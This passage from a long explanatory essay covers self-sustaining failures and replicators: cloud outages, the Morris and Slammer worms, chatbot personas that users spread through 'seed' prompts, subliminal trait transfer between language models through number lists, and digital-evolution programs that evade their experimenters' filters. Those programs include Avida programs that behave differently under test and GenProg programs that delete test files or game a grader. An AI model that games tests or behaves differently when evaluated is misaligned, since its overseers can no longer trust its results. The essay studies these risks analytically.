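Operators could avoid the problem by keeping the load below the safe level, but that is expensive. The service in the example would need more than twice its capacity to handle 70 requests a second safely. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second and sits behind a cache, a store of recent answers. When the cache handles 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle, its answers time out, and nothing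 refills the cache.

### How common and how long

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, although some reports were too vague for them to be certain. They added one case from inside Twitter. Metastable failures seem to be uncommon overall but more frequent among severe outages. They caused at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade.

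Eighteen of the 21 public cases have a recorded duration. The shortest lasted about ten minutes, the longest lasted more than three days, and the median was about 5.6 hours. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 cases, including all five in this table.

| Outage | Duration | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Cloud, June 2021 | 73.5 hours | Reduced load, changed a policy, fixed the bug |
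| Amazon, April 2011 | 66.7 hours | Reversed a change, changed a policy, reduced load, added capacity |
| Google Compute Engine, October 2019 | 21.5 hours | Reduced load, restarted machines, added capacity |
| Amazon, December 2021 | 9.3 hours | Moved and reduced load |
| Microsoft Azure DNS, April 2021 | 1.2 hours | Added capacity, with help from automation |

These durations cover the whole incident, including the time before engineers removed the original cause. The survey also includes only failures serious enough for a public report, so a typical metastable failure is probably shorter.

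### Repair without resistance

Nothing in Amazon's lease program worked against the engineers' limits or restarts, as Carlsmith would expect of a system that does not seek power. But the outage continued after people had noticed, understood and corrected the original fault. They then had to find and break a loop that had formed after the outage began.

Reducing load was the most common remedy in the survey. Engineers also restarted machines to empty their queues, added capacity or changed the rules for retries. A few systems needed less help. One database cluster had been using only 10% to 30% of its capacity, so it recovered by itself when the trigger ended. In most other cases, recovery depended on people with working tools for turning traffic away and restarting machines.

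Engineers do not always understand the loop that keeps a failure going. In 2014, storage servers for Amazon's SimpleDB database overloaded a service they had to contact regularly. After several retries, the servers stopped trying and went out of use. Engineers concluded that the servers had stopped too soon and decided to make them keep retrying. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can make an overload much worse. About a year later, DynamoDB storage servers that kept retrying caused a similar failure.

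Automated repair can also go wrong. Facebook's *More details on today's outage* (2010) describes a program that replaced invalid settings in a cache with values from a permanent store. It worked well when only the cache was wrong, but when the permanent store also held an invalid value, the program did much more damage than it fixed, and users could not reach Facebook for about two and a half hours.

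### When the repair tools fail too

CrowdStrike's crashed machines could not receive the correction, but the company's engineers could still prepare and send it. Amazon's engineers lost some important internal tools for almost an hour and a half, and Facebook's engineers lost far more on 4 October 2021.

Facebook (2021) traces that outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. An engineer ran a command to measure spare capacity, but it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool to block such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping the command. The company declined to give Communications of the ACM further details.

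A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing their location to the rest of the internet when they cannot reach its data centres, because losing contact usually means their own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they all lost contact and stopped announcing at once, so nobody outside could find them even though they were still running.

Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which it had made hard to enter, and the equipment inside was hard to alter even in person. Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* reports that the site was unreachable from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC.

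Meanwhile, apps and users kept trying to connect. Martinho and Strickx, writing for Cloudflare, report that DNS services around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual. Cloudflare's own service handled the load with little trouble, but a smaller one might have slowed down for people who were not using Facebook.

Facebook's outage was not strictly metastable, because its services could return once engineers had reconnected the backbone. It was harder to fix than Amazon's because the failure had cut engineers off from its cause. Restarting was also risky, because a sudden surge of traffic could have caused new crashes, and some data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than normal. Facebook restored services gradually, as it had practised in drills, though none of those drills had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

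Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, and the same advice applies to repair tools. An emergency network that shared no equipment with the main one might have saved Facebook hours, but an intruder could also use any extra way in. Facebook decided that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is reasonable for a social network, which can be down for an afternoon without lasting harm, but riskier for a system that does more damage every minute its operators can't reach it.

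## Computer worms and patterns that copy themselves between AI systems

A replicator makes copies of itself, or causes something else to make them, with or without a purpose. Computer worms are among the simplest examples. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs by itself and can copy a fully working version of itself to other machines. Amazon's overload kept itself going but did not copy itself to other companies' machines.

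### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). According to the ruling, he wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate, and he intended the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. The program fits the judges' account of his aims. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, analysed the worm at MIT and found nothing in it that destroyed data.

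To keep copies from piling up and being noticed, the worm checked each machine for an existing copy and normally did not install another if the answer was "yes". Morris feared that programmers would block the worm by making clean machines give a false "yes", so he had it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He expected ordinary shutdowns, which happened every week or two, to clear away the extra copies.

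A rough calculation shows why they did not. Suppose the number of copies doubles every hour while nearly every machine the worm reaches is clean. Once every vulnerable machine has a copy, one attempt in seven still succeeds, so the number of copies doubles every seven hours instead of levelling off. A day after that point, each machine has about 11 copies, and after a week it would have almost 17 million if it could run that many.

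The check was also faulty. Eichin and Rochlis found that if several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of one another, all but one of them became immune to later checks. The check could also fail if a busy machine responded too slowly. Extra copies slowed the machine and so made further copies more likely, much as retries prolong an overload.

Morris had a goal, but his worm had no model of the networks it crossed and made no plans. It also defeated his purpose, because it overloaded machines and people noticed it. A builder's intentions are therefore a poor guide to how a replicator will spread. Morris had done much of the search for ways past barriers himself, by finding the security holes before the worm started.

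The worm did carry out one search itself, trying lists of likely passwords and using the ones that worked. Spafford reports that this quickly broke more than half of the passwords at some sites. The premise that a system without goals does not search is therefore too strong, since such a system can search among options its author has chosen. But the worm could not look for a new kind of route. One early defence was to rename the compiler, a standard program the worm needed on each machine. The compiler still worked, but the worm could not find it. The worm's copies did not change as they spread, unlike some replicators in digital evolution experiments, which have adapted to barriers.

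### How far it spread and what stopped it

The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 machines has a weak basis. *Computer Security*, a US General Accounting Office report (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), traces it to press accounts. Someone had reportedly estimated that the worm infected 10% of MIT's machines, then applied that share to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. But the worm could infect only two types of computer, and other sites had more or fewer of them than MIT.

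A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines. The lower end of that range is doubtful. According to a message from Stanford cited by Eichin and Rochlis, the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, and the message gave a figure of about 2,500. Even if that figure included uninfected machines, more than 1,250 were infected at Stanford alone.

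R was clearly above 1 on the first night. The worm had infected thousands of machines by early the next morning, and going from one machine to 2,000 takes 11 doublings, so the number of infected machines doubled about once an hour or faster.

People then brought R down. Programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures by 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after the release, and had patches for all the flaws by about 9 p.m. The worm was gone from most sites by Friday evening, two days after it appeared. Its excessive copying helped, because it slowed machines and people noticed. If the check had worked, the worm would have done less damage each hour but might have lasted much longer.

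Disconnecting a site from the network was effective, but many sites only turned off their mail. That did not stop the worm, which had other routes, and it cut those sites off from the instructions for removing it. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous warning with advice on how to stop the worm, but Eichin and Rochlis found that the warning sat for 20 hours at a single mail relay. Cleaning machines one at a time didn't always work. At MIT's Statistics Center, infected neighbours kept reinfecting machines that staff had cleaned.

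### Slammer and logistic growth

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, attacked machines running Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. A fix that took half a day would have been useless against it, though that was a reasonable time for a worm that doubled every hour or so. In an announcement that January, Moore and colleagues estimated that Slammer had infected at least 75,000 machines, and probably many more. The total was hard to estimate because of an error in how the worm chose random addresses.

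A worm that picks its targets at random finds fewer new ones as it spreads, because more of its attempts reach machines that already have it. Logistic growth describes this. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, I the number infected at time t, and b the number of others that each infected machine infects per second while nearly all are clean. Then

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N),

where the expression in brackets is the share of machines still clean. If the worm starts on one machine, the solution is

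I = N/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−bt)).

A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives b = ln 2/8.5, or about 0.082. The table uses that value and N = 75,000.

| Time since start | Infected, if targets never ran out | Infected, logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 72,700 |
| 4 minutes | 316 million | 75,000 |

The two columns are the same for the first minute, so early growth doesn't reveal the limit. The logistic curve passes 50% of machines after 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90% 27 seconds later.

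*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the measurements, shows that the real worm followed this kind of curve for only roughly the first 40 seconds. After about three minutes, the copies were together making more than 55 million attempts a second. Growth then slowed because large parts of the network lacked the bandwidth to carry more. In the equation, congestion lowers b, while saturation lowers the share of machines not yet infected. A physical replicator such as grey goo would also need raw materials.

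Slammer's R depends on how long a machine stayed infected. If the average was D seconds, then

R = bD(1 − I/N).

To keep R below 1 from the start, people would have had to disconnect the average machine within 1/b, or about 12 seconds. For Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 40 minutes according to the slides, the limit was about 58 minutes. A well-prepared team could perhaps disconnect machines within 58 minutes, but nobody could do it by hand within 12 seconds.

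If the average Slammer infection lasted an hour, each infected machine would at first have infected about 290 others (R ≈ 290). R would have fallen below 1 only when about 0.3% of vulnerable machines were still uninfected. Saturation and congestion therefore ended the growth. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues judge the human response ineffective. The worm overloaded networks and knocked out database servers, though it had no destructive payload.

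A worm can also keep spreading after the number of infected machines stops growing. Blaster infected more than 100,000 Windows machines in its first week in August 2003 and was still infecting new ones more than a year later, so for much of that time each infected machine probably infected about one other on average.

### Chatbot personas that users pass on

In 2025 some chatbot users began to post prompts that could bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes this pattern, based on a manual search of at least hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. A user comes to believe that a persona has "awakened" in ChatGPT. The persona writes repeatedly about spirals, recursion and its own awareness, and the user posts its messages online.

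Some users also post "seeds", short prompts written to produce the same kind of persona. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5. Other users save longer descriptions called "spores", which let a particular persona resume in a new session or on another company's model.

This evidence is much weaker than the measurements of Slammer. Lopez found few full transcripts and gives no count of cases. Lopez also worked from public posts, which leave out people who tried a seed and lost interest. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a "project", such as spreading seeds. If that is right, each project would have to produce more than three new cases on average for R to exceed 1.

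The timing suggests that most cases did not come from seeds. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Lopez traced the vast majority to GPT-4o and suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise, about a month before OpenAI released and withdrew the version that flattered users. The personas' themes also seem to have arisen independently in most cases, since some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts.

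If so, most cases were separate chains that started from one model, like the computers that received CrowdStrike's file. Cases could then rise quickly even with R well below 1. The decline in August 2025 fits this explanation. It came when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although the company brought the model back within days. Seeds still worked about half the time on GPT-5, so a chain with R well above 1 should have continued. But Lopez wrote only weeks later and mentions other reasons for recovery, such as a chatbot telling a lie too obvious to believe.

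If R was indeed low, changing the model would help more than deleting seeds from forums, because prevention then does more good than containment.

One commenter on the post objected to calling the personas parasites, because users may believe that a persona is a sentient being in trouble, which would make their posts misguided altruism. The commenter compared the post to an account of Christianity that describes a text infecting people and never mentions what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that the copying can be studied without deciding whether the personas' claims are true. That seems right, but predicting how far the prompts will spread still requires explaining why people pass on this text and ignore most of what ChatGPT writes. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, asks what the parasite analogy predicts.

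Lopez leaves open whether the personas act deliberately. Even if they do not, the people who copy the prompts are agents and can plan around a barrier. When moderators of ordinary forums removed the posts, users often set up their own forums. A replicator without goals may therefore get past barriers if the people who copy it want it to spread.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can pass from one model to another through training data without any user posting anything. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest without telling it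 about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5. Transfer largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, the model that developers start from before further training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the mathematical explanation, which depends on both models starting from the same weights, or internal settings.

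A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's plus a small change δ, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step moves the student in the direction JᵀJδ, and

δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the data are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and this is no longer guaranteed.

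Tang and colleagues tested how far the student and teacher must be the same model for the teacher's preference to pass to the student. They trained many small students and compared each one's preference for the teacher's favorite animal with that of control students, whose teacher had no such preference. The table gives the share of students with a stronger preference than every control, and the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

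| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for versions of one small model, Pythia, and the last pairs Pythia with another model family, OLMo. Tang and colleagues conclude that transfer does not require any of these shared properties. But it is far weaker without them, and the medians cover only the students in which it worked best.

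Results are similar in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two student models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student named them in a few percent. Before training, the Llama model had not named cats in any of 1,000 answers, so a little of the preference did transfer. Each setting had only one run, but the same gap appeared in smaller repeats.

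Skills can pass between models in this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student was then trained on those answers. In the best setup, the student's letter-counting score rose from about 27% to 59.8%. The skill hardly transferred between model families. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

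*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that a preference acts like a constant push on the teacher model's internal activity, and that the student model learns the same push because it helps predict the teacher's output. Part of the push is specific to one model. In tests with ten traits, the push helped predict text most reliably when the same model had produced that text.

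Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. They found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the instruction that opens each conversation. Student models trained with Qwen's standard instruction mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers when given that instruction, but in at most about 13% when given none. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. Both results may hold, since the models and training methods differed.

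These studies follow a trait for one step, from teacher to student, so R can't be calculated from them. R would depend on how many models developers train on each model's output and how often those models pick up the trait. If developers train four models from the same base and half pick up the trait, R is 2. If the four come from other families and each has a 5% chance of picking it up, R is 0.2. The trait may also weaken at each step. Developers have to train a new model for every generation, so they have far more time to respond than they would with a worm.

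That time helps only if somebody notices the problem. In Pythia, number lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer, so a developer could inspect every line and find nothing wrong. Training on a different base model is a better barrier, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites evidence that traits hidden in ordinary prose cross between model families. Developers who train on prose from one another's models would therefore get less protection from using different base models than the number experiments suggest.

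## Digital evolution experiments that got past their experimenters' limits

Every copy of the Morris worm was identical, so renaming the compiler on a machine worked against all of them. Digital evolution experiments study what happens when copies differ. In one kind, the researcher starts with a program that can copy itself, allows copying errors, and makes the copies compete for computer time and memory. Versions that copy themselves faster become more common without anyone choosing them.

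Other experiments work more like horse breeding. The researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each program, and the computer makes more copies of the programs with high scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results from people who ran such experiments. In several, programs got past a limit the researcher had set on purpose.

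### Ofria's filter

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, helped create Avida, a digital evolution system. Its programs receive numbers, and a program that performs certain calculations gets more computer time, so it copies itself faster.

Ofria wanted to know how programs adapt when copying errors are frequent. They can adapt by becoming robust, so that further errors do less harm. But some errors also make a program faster, and he wanted to study robustness without that effect. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system therefore paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment to measure how fast it copied itself, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

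Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise, which confused Ofria. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs now stopped copying when they received them. These programs passed the test because they seemed not to copy at all, then copied faster than their parents in the main environment, where the inputs were different. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

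Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising, because some programs now performed the rewarded calculations only part of the time. A program that did a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test. If it passed, it went back to the main population, where it gained from doing the calculation.

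He finally tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and deleted any program, as it ran, that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. That worked, probably because there was no longer a separate test in which a program could behave differently.

None of these programs had a model of Ofria or his test. Mutation produced many variants, and a few happened to stop replicating when given the test's inputs. Fast programs with this quirk survived and passed it on, while the filter deleted the other fast programs. The results were as misleading as a deceptive agent's would have been, even though these programs, like Carlsmith's planes and rockets, were not trying to pass a test.

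A filter that catches most variants may not help for long. Suppose one faster program gets through, copies itself 10% faster than the rest, and is not wiped out early by bad luck. If x₀ is its initial share of the population, its share x after t generations follows

x/(1 − x) = 1.1ᵗ · x₀/(1 − x₀).

If a variant that gets through the test starts as one program in 1,000, its descendants make up half the population after about 73 generations. If the test catches 99% of such variants instead of 50%, the average wait for the first one to get through is 50 times as long, but its descendants then spread just as fast. This assumes that exact copies of the variant do not have to pass the test again, as in Ofria's system, which ran the test only when a mutation occurred.

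### What selection needs

Selection needs four things to defeat a barrier: copying, variation among the copies, inheritance, and a filter that lets at least some variants through.

A filter becomes less effective if the programs that survive it pass on what got them through. Suppose a filter deletes all but 1,000 of a million programs, and the survivors copy themselves until there are a million again. If 99% of the copies inherit whatever got their parent through, 99% of the new population will pass next time. If they inherit nothing relevant, only 0.1% will pass, however many times the filter has been used. Random noise that gets past a checksum is like the second case, because one message getting through doesn't make the next more likely to.

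The other conditions matter just as much. A variant that cannot copy itself may pass the filter, but it remains a single case. If the copies do not vary, they all fail at the same barrier. If no variant within reach can pass the filter, there is nothing to select.

When all four conditions hold, a population of replicators searches through many variants and keeps those that work, although no program in it compares them. The premise that only agents search is therefore false for such populations. The population's makeup stores the results, since variants that work become common and those that fail disappear.

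Evolutionary search is wasteful and short-sighted compared with planning. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs could evolve their own mutation rate. Most mutations are harmful, so selection favoured programs that did not mutate at all, and the population lost its ability to adapt. An agent that understood the situation might have accepted some losses for future gains.

Selection can sometimes cross a barrier that requires a temporary loss of fitness, though such barriers are harder to cross. Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how programs evolve the ability to tell whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, the most complex calculation the system rewarded. About half the populations acquired it, each in a different way. In two cases, the path included a mutation that halved a program's fitness, but the change became useful after a later mutation.

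### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built an earlier system called Tierra, which he describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Each run began with one handwritten program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The computer's memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and the programs in it took turns on the processor. When memory was about 80% full, the system began to remove programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. It also flipped one bit, on average, for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

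Ray gave each program a block of memory that no other program could write to, much as a cell membrane keeps outside material from disrupting a cell. Other programs could still read and run the code in that block.

This gap allowed parasites to evolve. The original program marked places in its code with short patterns, one at its end and another at the start of its copying section. A single flipped bit could turn the second pattern into the first. The program would then treat the start of its copying section as its own end, measure its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and produce offspring without a copying section.

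A 45-instruction program lacks the copying section, so it cannot reproduce alone and its R in isolation is zero. But when it looks for that section, the system also searches nearby memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If a complete program lies within that distance, the short one uses its neighbour's copying section to copy itself. It never breaks the write protection, and because it is shorter, copying it takes less work. These parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, or about half an hour on Ray's laptop.

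Programs of 79 instructions then evolved, and some of them resisted the parasites. These 79-instruction programs dominated some runs for long periods, while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Some later parasites overcame this resistance. Other programs evolved that took over a parasite's processor time when it tried to use their code, which drove the parasites to extinction.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex interactions appeared the first time it ran without crashing. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original.

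The parasites show that a failure can happen without breaking through a barrier. The write protection worked throughout, but it did not cover everything one program could do with another. Ray had not designed the parasites, and a single wrong bit produced the first one.

### Copying programs from random code

Avida and Tierra both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked in *Computational Life* whether self-copying programs could arise from random code with no fitness function to reward copying.

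The experimenters filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In their main programming language, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, and most of the rest do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated them again. The instructions can change and copy bytes, so a string can alter both itself and its partner. The computer also changed a small share of bytes at random.

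Self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. In a variant with no random changes and a fixed pattern of pairings, they took over in about half of the runs. They took over within 128 epochs in only three of 1,000 runs, so copying programs present at the start cannot explain most of the later takeovers.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also placed one handwritten copying program in an otherwise random population. It led to a takeover within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. A lone copier is easily lost because the program it is paired with may run first and overwrite it.

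Whether self-copying programs took over depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over in almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, they never took over, even after billions of executions. Copying is possible in SUBLEQ, but the shortest self-copying program the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long. They suspect that length matters because longer programs are less likely to arise by chance.

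The arrangement of the programs also affects how fast copiers spread. When any two programs can interact, a copier that doubles each epoch needs about 17 epochs to fill a population of 131,072. A square grid with the same number of programs would be about 362 programs wide. In the researchers' grid experiments, each program could interact only with others up to two places away, so a copier in the middle of this grid would need at least 90 epochs to reach the edges. Limiting contact slows the spread without stopping it, which leaves more time to respond.

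*Computational Life* concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves. A later study by the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), changed that explanation. The team built a detector that could find a copier before it took over, and used it to compare interaction with chance.

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
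|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful byte made common | 94,000 |

With a suitable mix of bytes, random sampling found copiers much faster than interaction did. But a copier needs to interact with other programs to spread. In other experiments, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that combined copied fragments beyond a set level of complexity. Copiers still appeared, but they did not take over.

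The later result is encouraging for containment because it suggests that replicators can be stopped from spreading even in some systems where it may be unrealistic to prevent them from ever appearing.

### High scores without the intended result

Selection can also get past a limit when the researcher scores programs directly. Lehman and colleagues describe three cases from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one, the program was supposed to sort numbers. The test checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

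In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. They stayed within the limit because they used no processor time, but they never finished.

In the third case, one program disabled the test that filtered the whole population. The test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. The program deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, every program then got a perfect score.

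Similar problems arise when the changes come from a language model instead of random mutation. In 2025, developers used such a system to evolve faster code for graphics processors, and some of the high-scoring programs had exploited a flaw in the test that checked their answers. A language model can suggest much better changes than random mutation, so this kind of search may find a loophole in far fewer attempts.

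### How a dying chain can escape

Most of these experiments start with programs that already spread well enough to persist. But selection can matter even when R is below 1, because each failure in a chain is another chance for a mutation. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) studies this in diseases that jump from animals to people. A poorly adapted germ may infect only a few people before its chain ends. *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks*, a guide to software based on their model, calls these "stuttering chains". A mutation during such a chain may raise the germ's R above 1 and lead to a lasting epidemic.

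The same reasoning applies to any replicator. Leaving out the first case, a chain with a constant R below 1 makes R/(1 − R) copies on average. If m is the chance that a copy mutates into a form that can spread, and h is the chance that this form takes hold instead of dying out early, then the probability that one introduction escapes is approximately

E = m · h · R/(1 − R).

Suppose R is 0.9, one copy in 1,000 mutates into a spreading form, and half of those take hold. If the number of further cases follows a Poisson distribution, a mutant with an R of about 1.4 would take hold half the time. The average chain makes 9 further copies, so

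E = 0.001 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.0045.

Each introduction therefore has less than a 1 in 200 chance of escaping. But the probability that at least one of 500 independent introductions escapes is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)⁵⁰⁰, or about 90%. The true figure is slightly lower, because a single long chain may produce more than one successful mutant.

| R before mutation | Further copies per chain | One introduction escapes | At least one of 500 escapes |
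|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.013% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.45% | 90% |

Reducing R is therefore worthwhile even when every chain already dies out. In the example, halving the number of introductions lowers the chance of an escape from 90% to 68%. Halving R instead lowers it to 18%, because the chains become much shorter and so fewer copies could mutate.

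After 100 introductions at R = 0.9, there is a 64% chance that every chain has died out, although each introduction was another opportunity to get past the barrier.

A barrier is much stronger if it takes two mutations to defeat. Suppose the intermediate form also has an R of 0.9 and each mutation occurs in one copy in 1,000. Each introduction then has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of escaping, and the chance that at least one of 500 escapes is only 2%. The advantage shrinks if the intermediate form spreads better than the original. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* models this kind of adaptation, in which each change can make the next transmission more likely.

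These calculations depend heavily on the mutation rate, which is often unknown. If one copy in a million mutates into a spreading form instead of one in 1,000, the chance that any of the 500 introductions escapes falls from 90% to about 0.2%.

### Selected stories and closed worlds

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody submitted experiments in which a filter simply worked. Because the stories were selected in this way, they cannot show how often selection gets past a limit, though Ofria's case shows that it can happen without an agent. Lehman and colleagues believe such surprises are common and that scientific papers usually leave them out, but they did not measure this. The experiments with random code are better evidence of frequency because the researchers counted how many of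 1,000 runs produced replicators. But those runs had no safety barrier, so they cannot show how often replicators escape one.

The programs in Avida and Tierra also never left their simulated worlds. Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer partly because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. The real computer handled his programs only as data, like the text in a word processor. Although programs got past limits inside the simulations, nothing in the reports suggests that any mutation could have let them escape.

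Evolution can still exploit interactions that an experiment's designers overlooked. In a university competition on an unlimited tic-tac-toe board, one evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to represent the enlarged board, ran out of memory and crashed. In another experiment, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip. The circuit relied on parts that were not connected to it, apparently through electromagnetic effects that a human designer would not have considered. Both cases show that isolating a system depends on knowing all the ways its parts can affect one another, though neither was an escape.

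Ray also thought that viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to real machine code stops a program from working. He designed Tierra's language to tolerate such changes. That is a good reason not to expect ordinary software to behave like Tierra, but later evidence is mixed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw copying programs emerge from random code in an emulation of the Z80, a real processor, and more capable copiers later replaced the early ones. But those programs were only 16 bytes long, and a random change is much less likely to improve a large program that depends on thousands of parts working together.

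Most deployed AI models do not copy themselves with variation, and this is the most important objection to applying these experiments to AI. A company makes exact copies of a model and decides where they run. A copy that avoids detection does not leave more descendants than the others, so the kind of selection Ofria saw cannot start among them.

However, developers can supply the missing conditions during development. If they train many versions of a model, discard those that fail a safety test and build the next versions from the rest, they provide copying, variation, inheritance and a filter. A trait that helps a version pass the test without making it safer can then become more common, even if no version plans to deceive anyone. This process has far fewer generations than an Avida run, so it tries far fewer variants. Developers can also make such a trait less likely to spread by keeping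 some tests out of the selection process and checking how models behave in use, much as Ofria stopped relying on a separate test.

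## The debate over accidental grey goo

Grey goo would be a physical counterpart to the programs in Avida and Tierra. It would consist of tiny machines that escape and build copies of themselves out of whatever they find, consuming living things in the process. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the fear of runaway self-copying machines to writers of the 1910s. The modern debate began with the American engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

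People in this debate often fail to separate three claims: that such machines are physically possible, that they could get loose by accident, and that people could contain them. Someone can consistently accept that the machines are possible and deny that an accident could produce them, and Drexler ended up holding roughly that view.

### Drexler's arithmetic

Drexler proposed an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that builds things by moving molecules into place. It has a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, a tape that supplies instructions, and conveyors that bring in fuel and raw materials. An assembler becomes a replicator if its tape describes the whole machine, including the tape itself.

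His estimate of the copying time, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, is simple. The parts add up to less than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. An arm that places a million atoms a second then needs 1,000 seconds to build a copy, or a little under 17 minutes. Working alone, the machine would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the number of machines after t seconds is

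N = 2^(t/1000).

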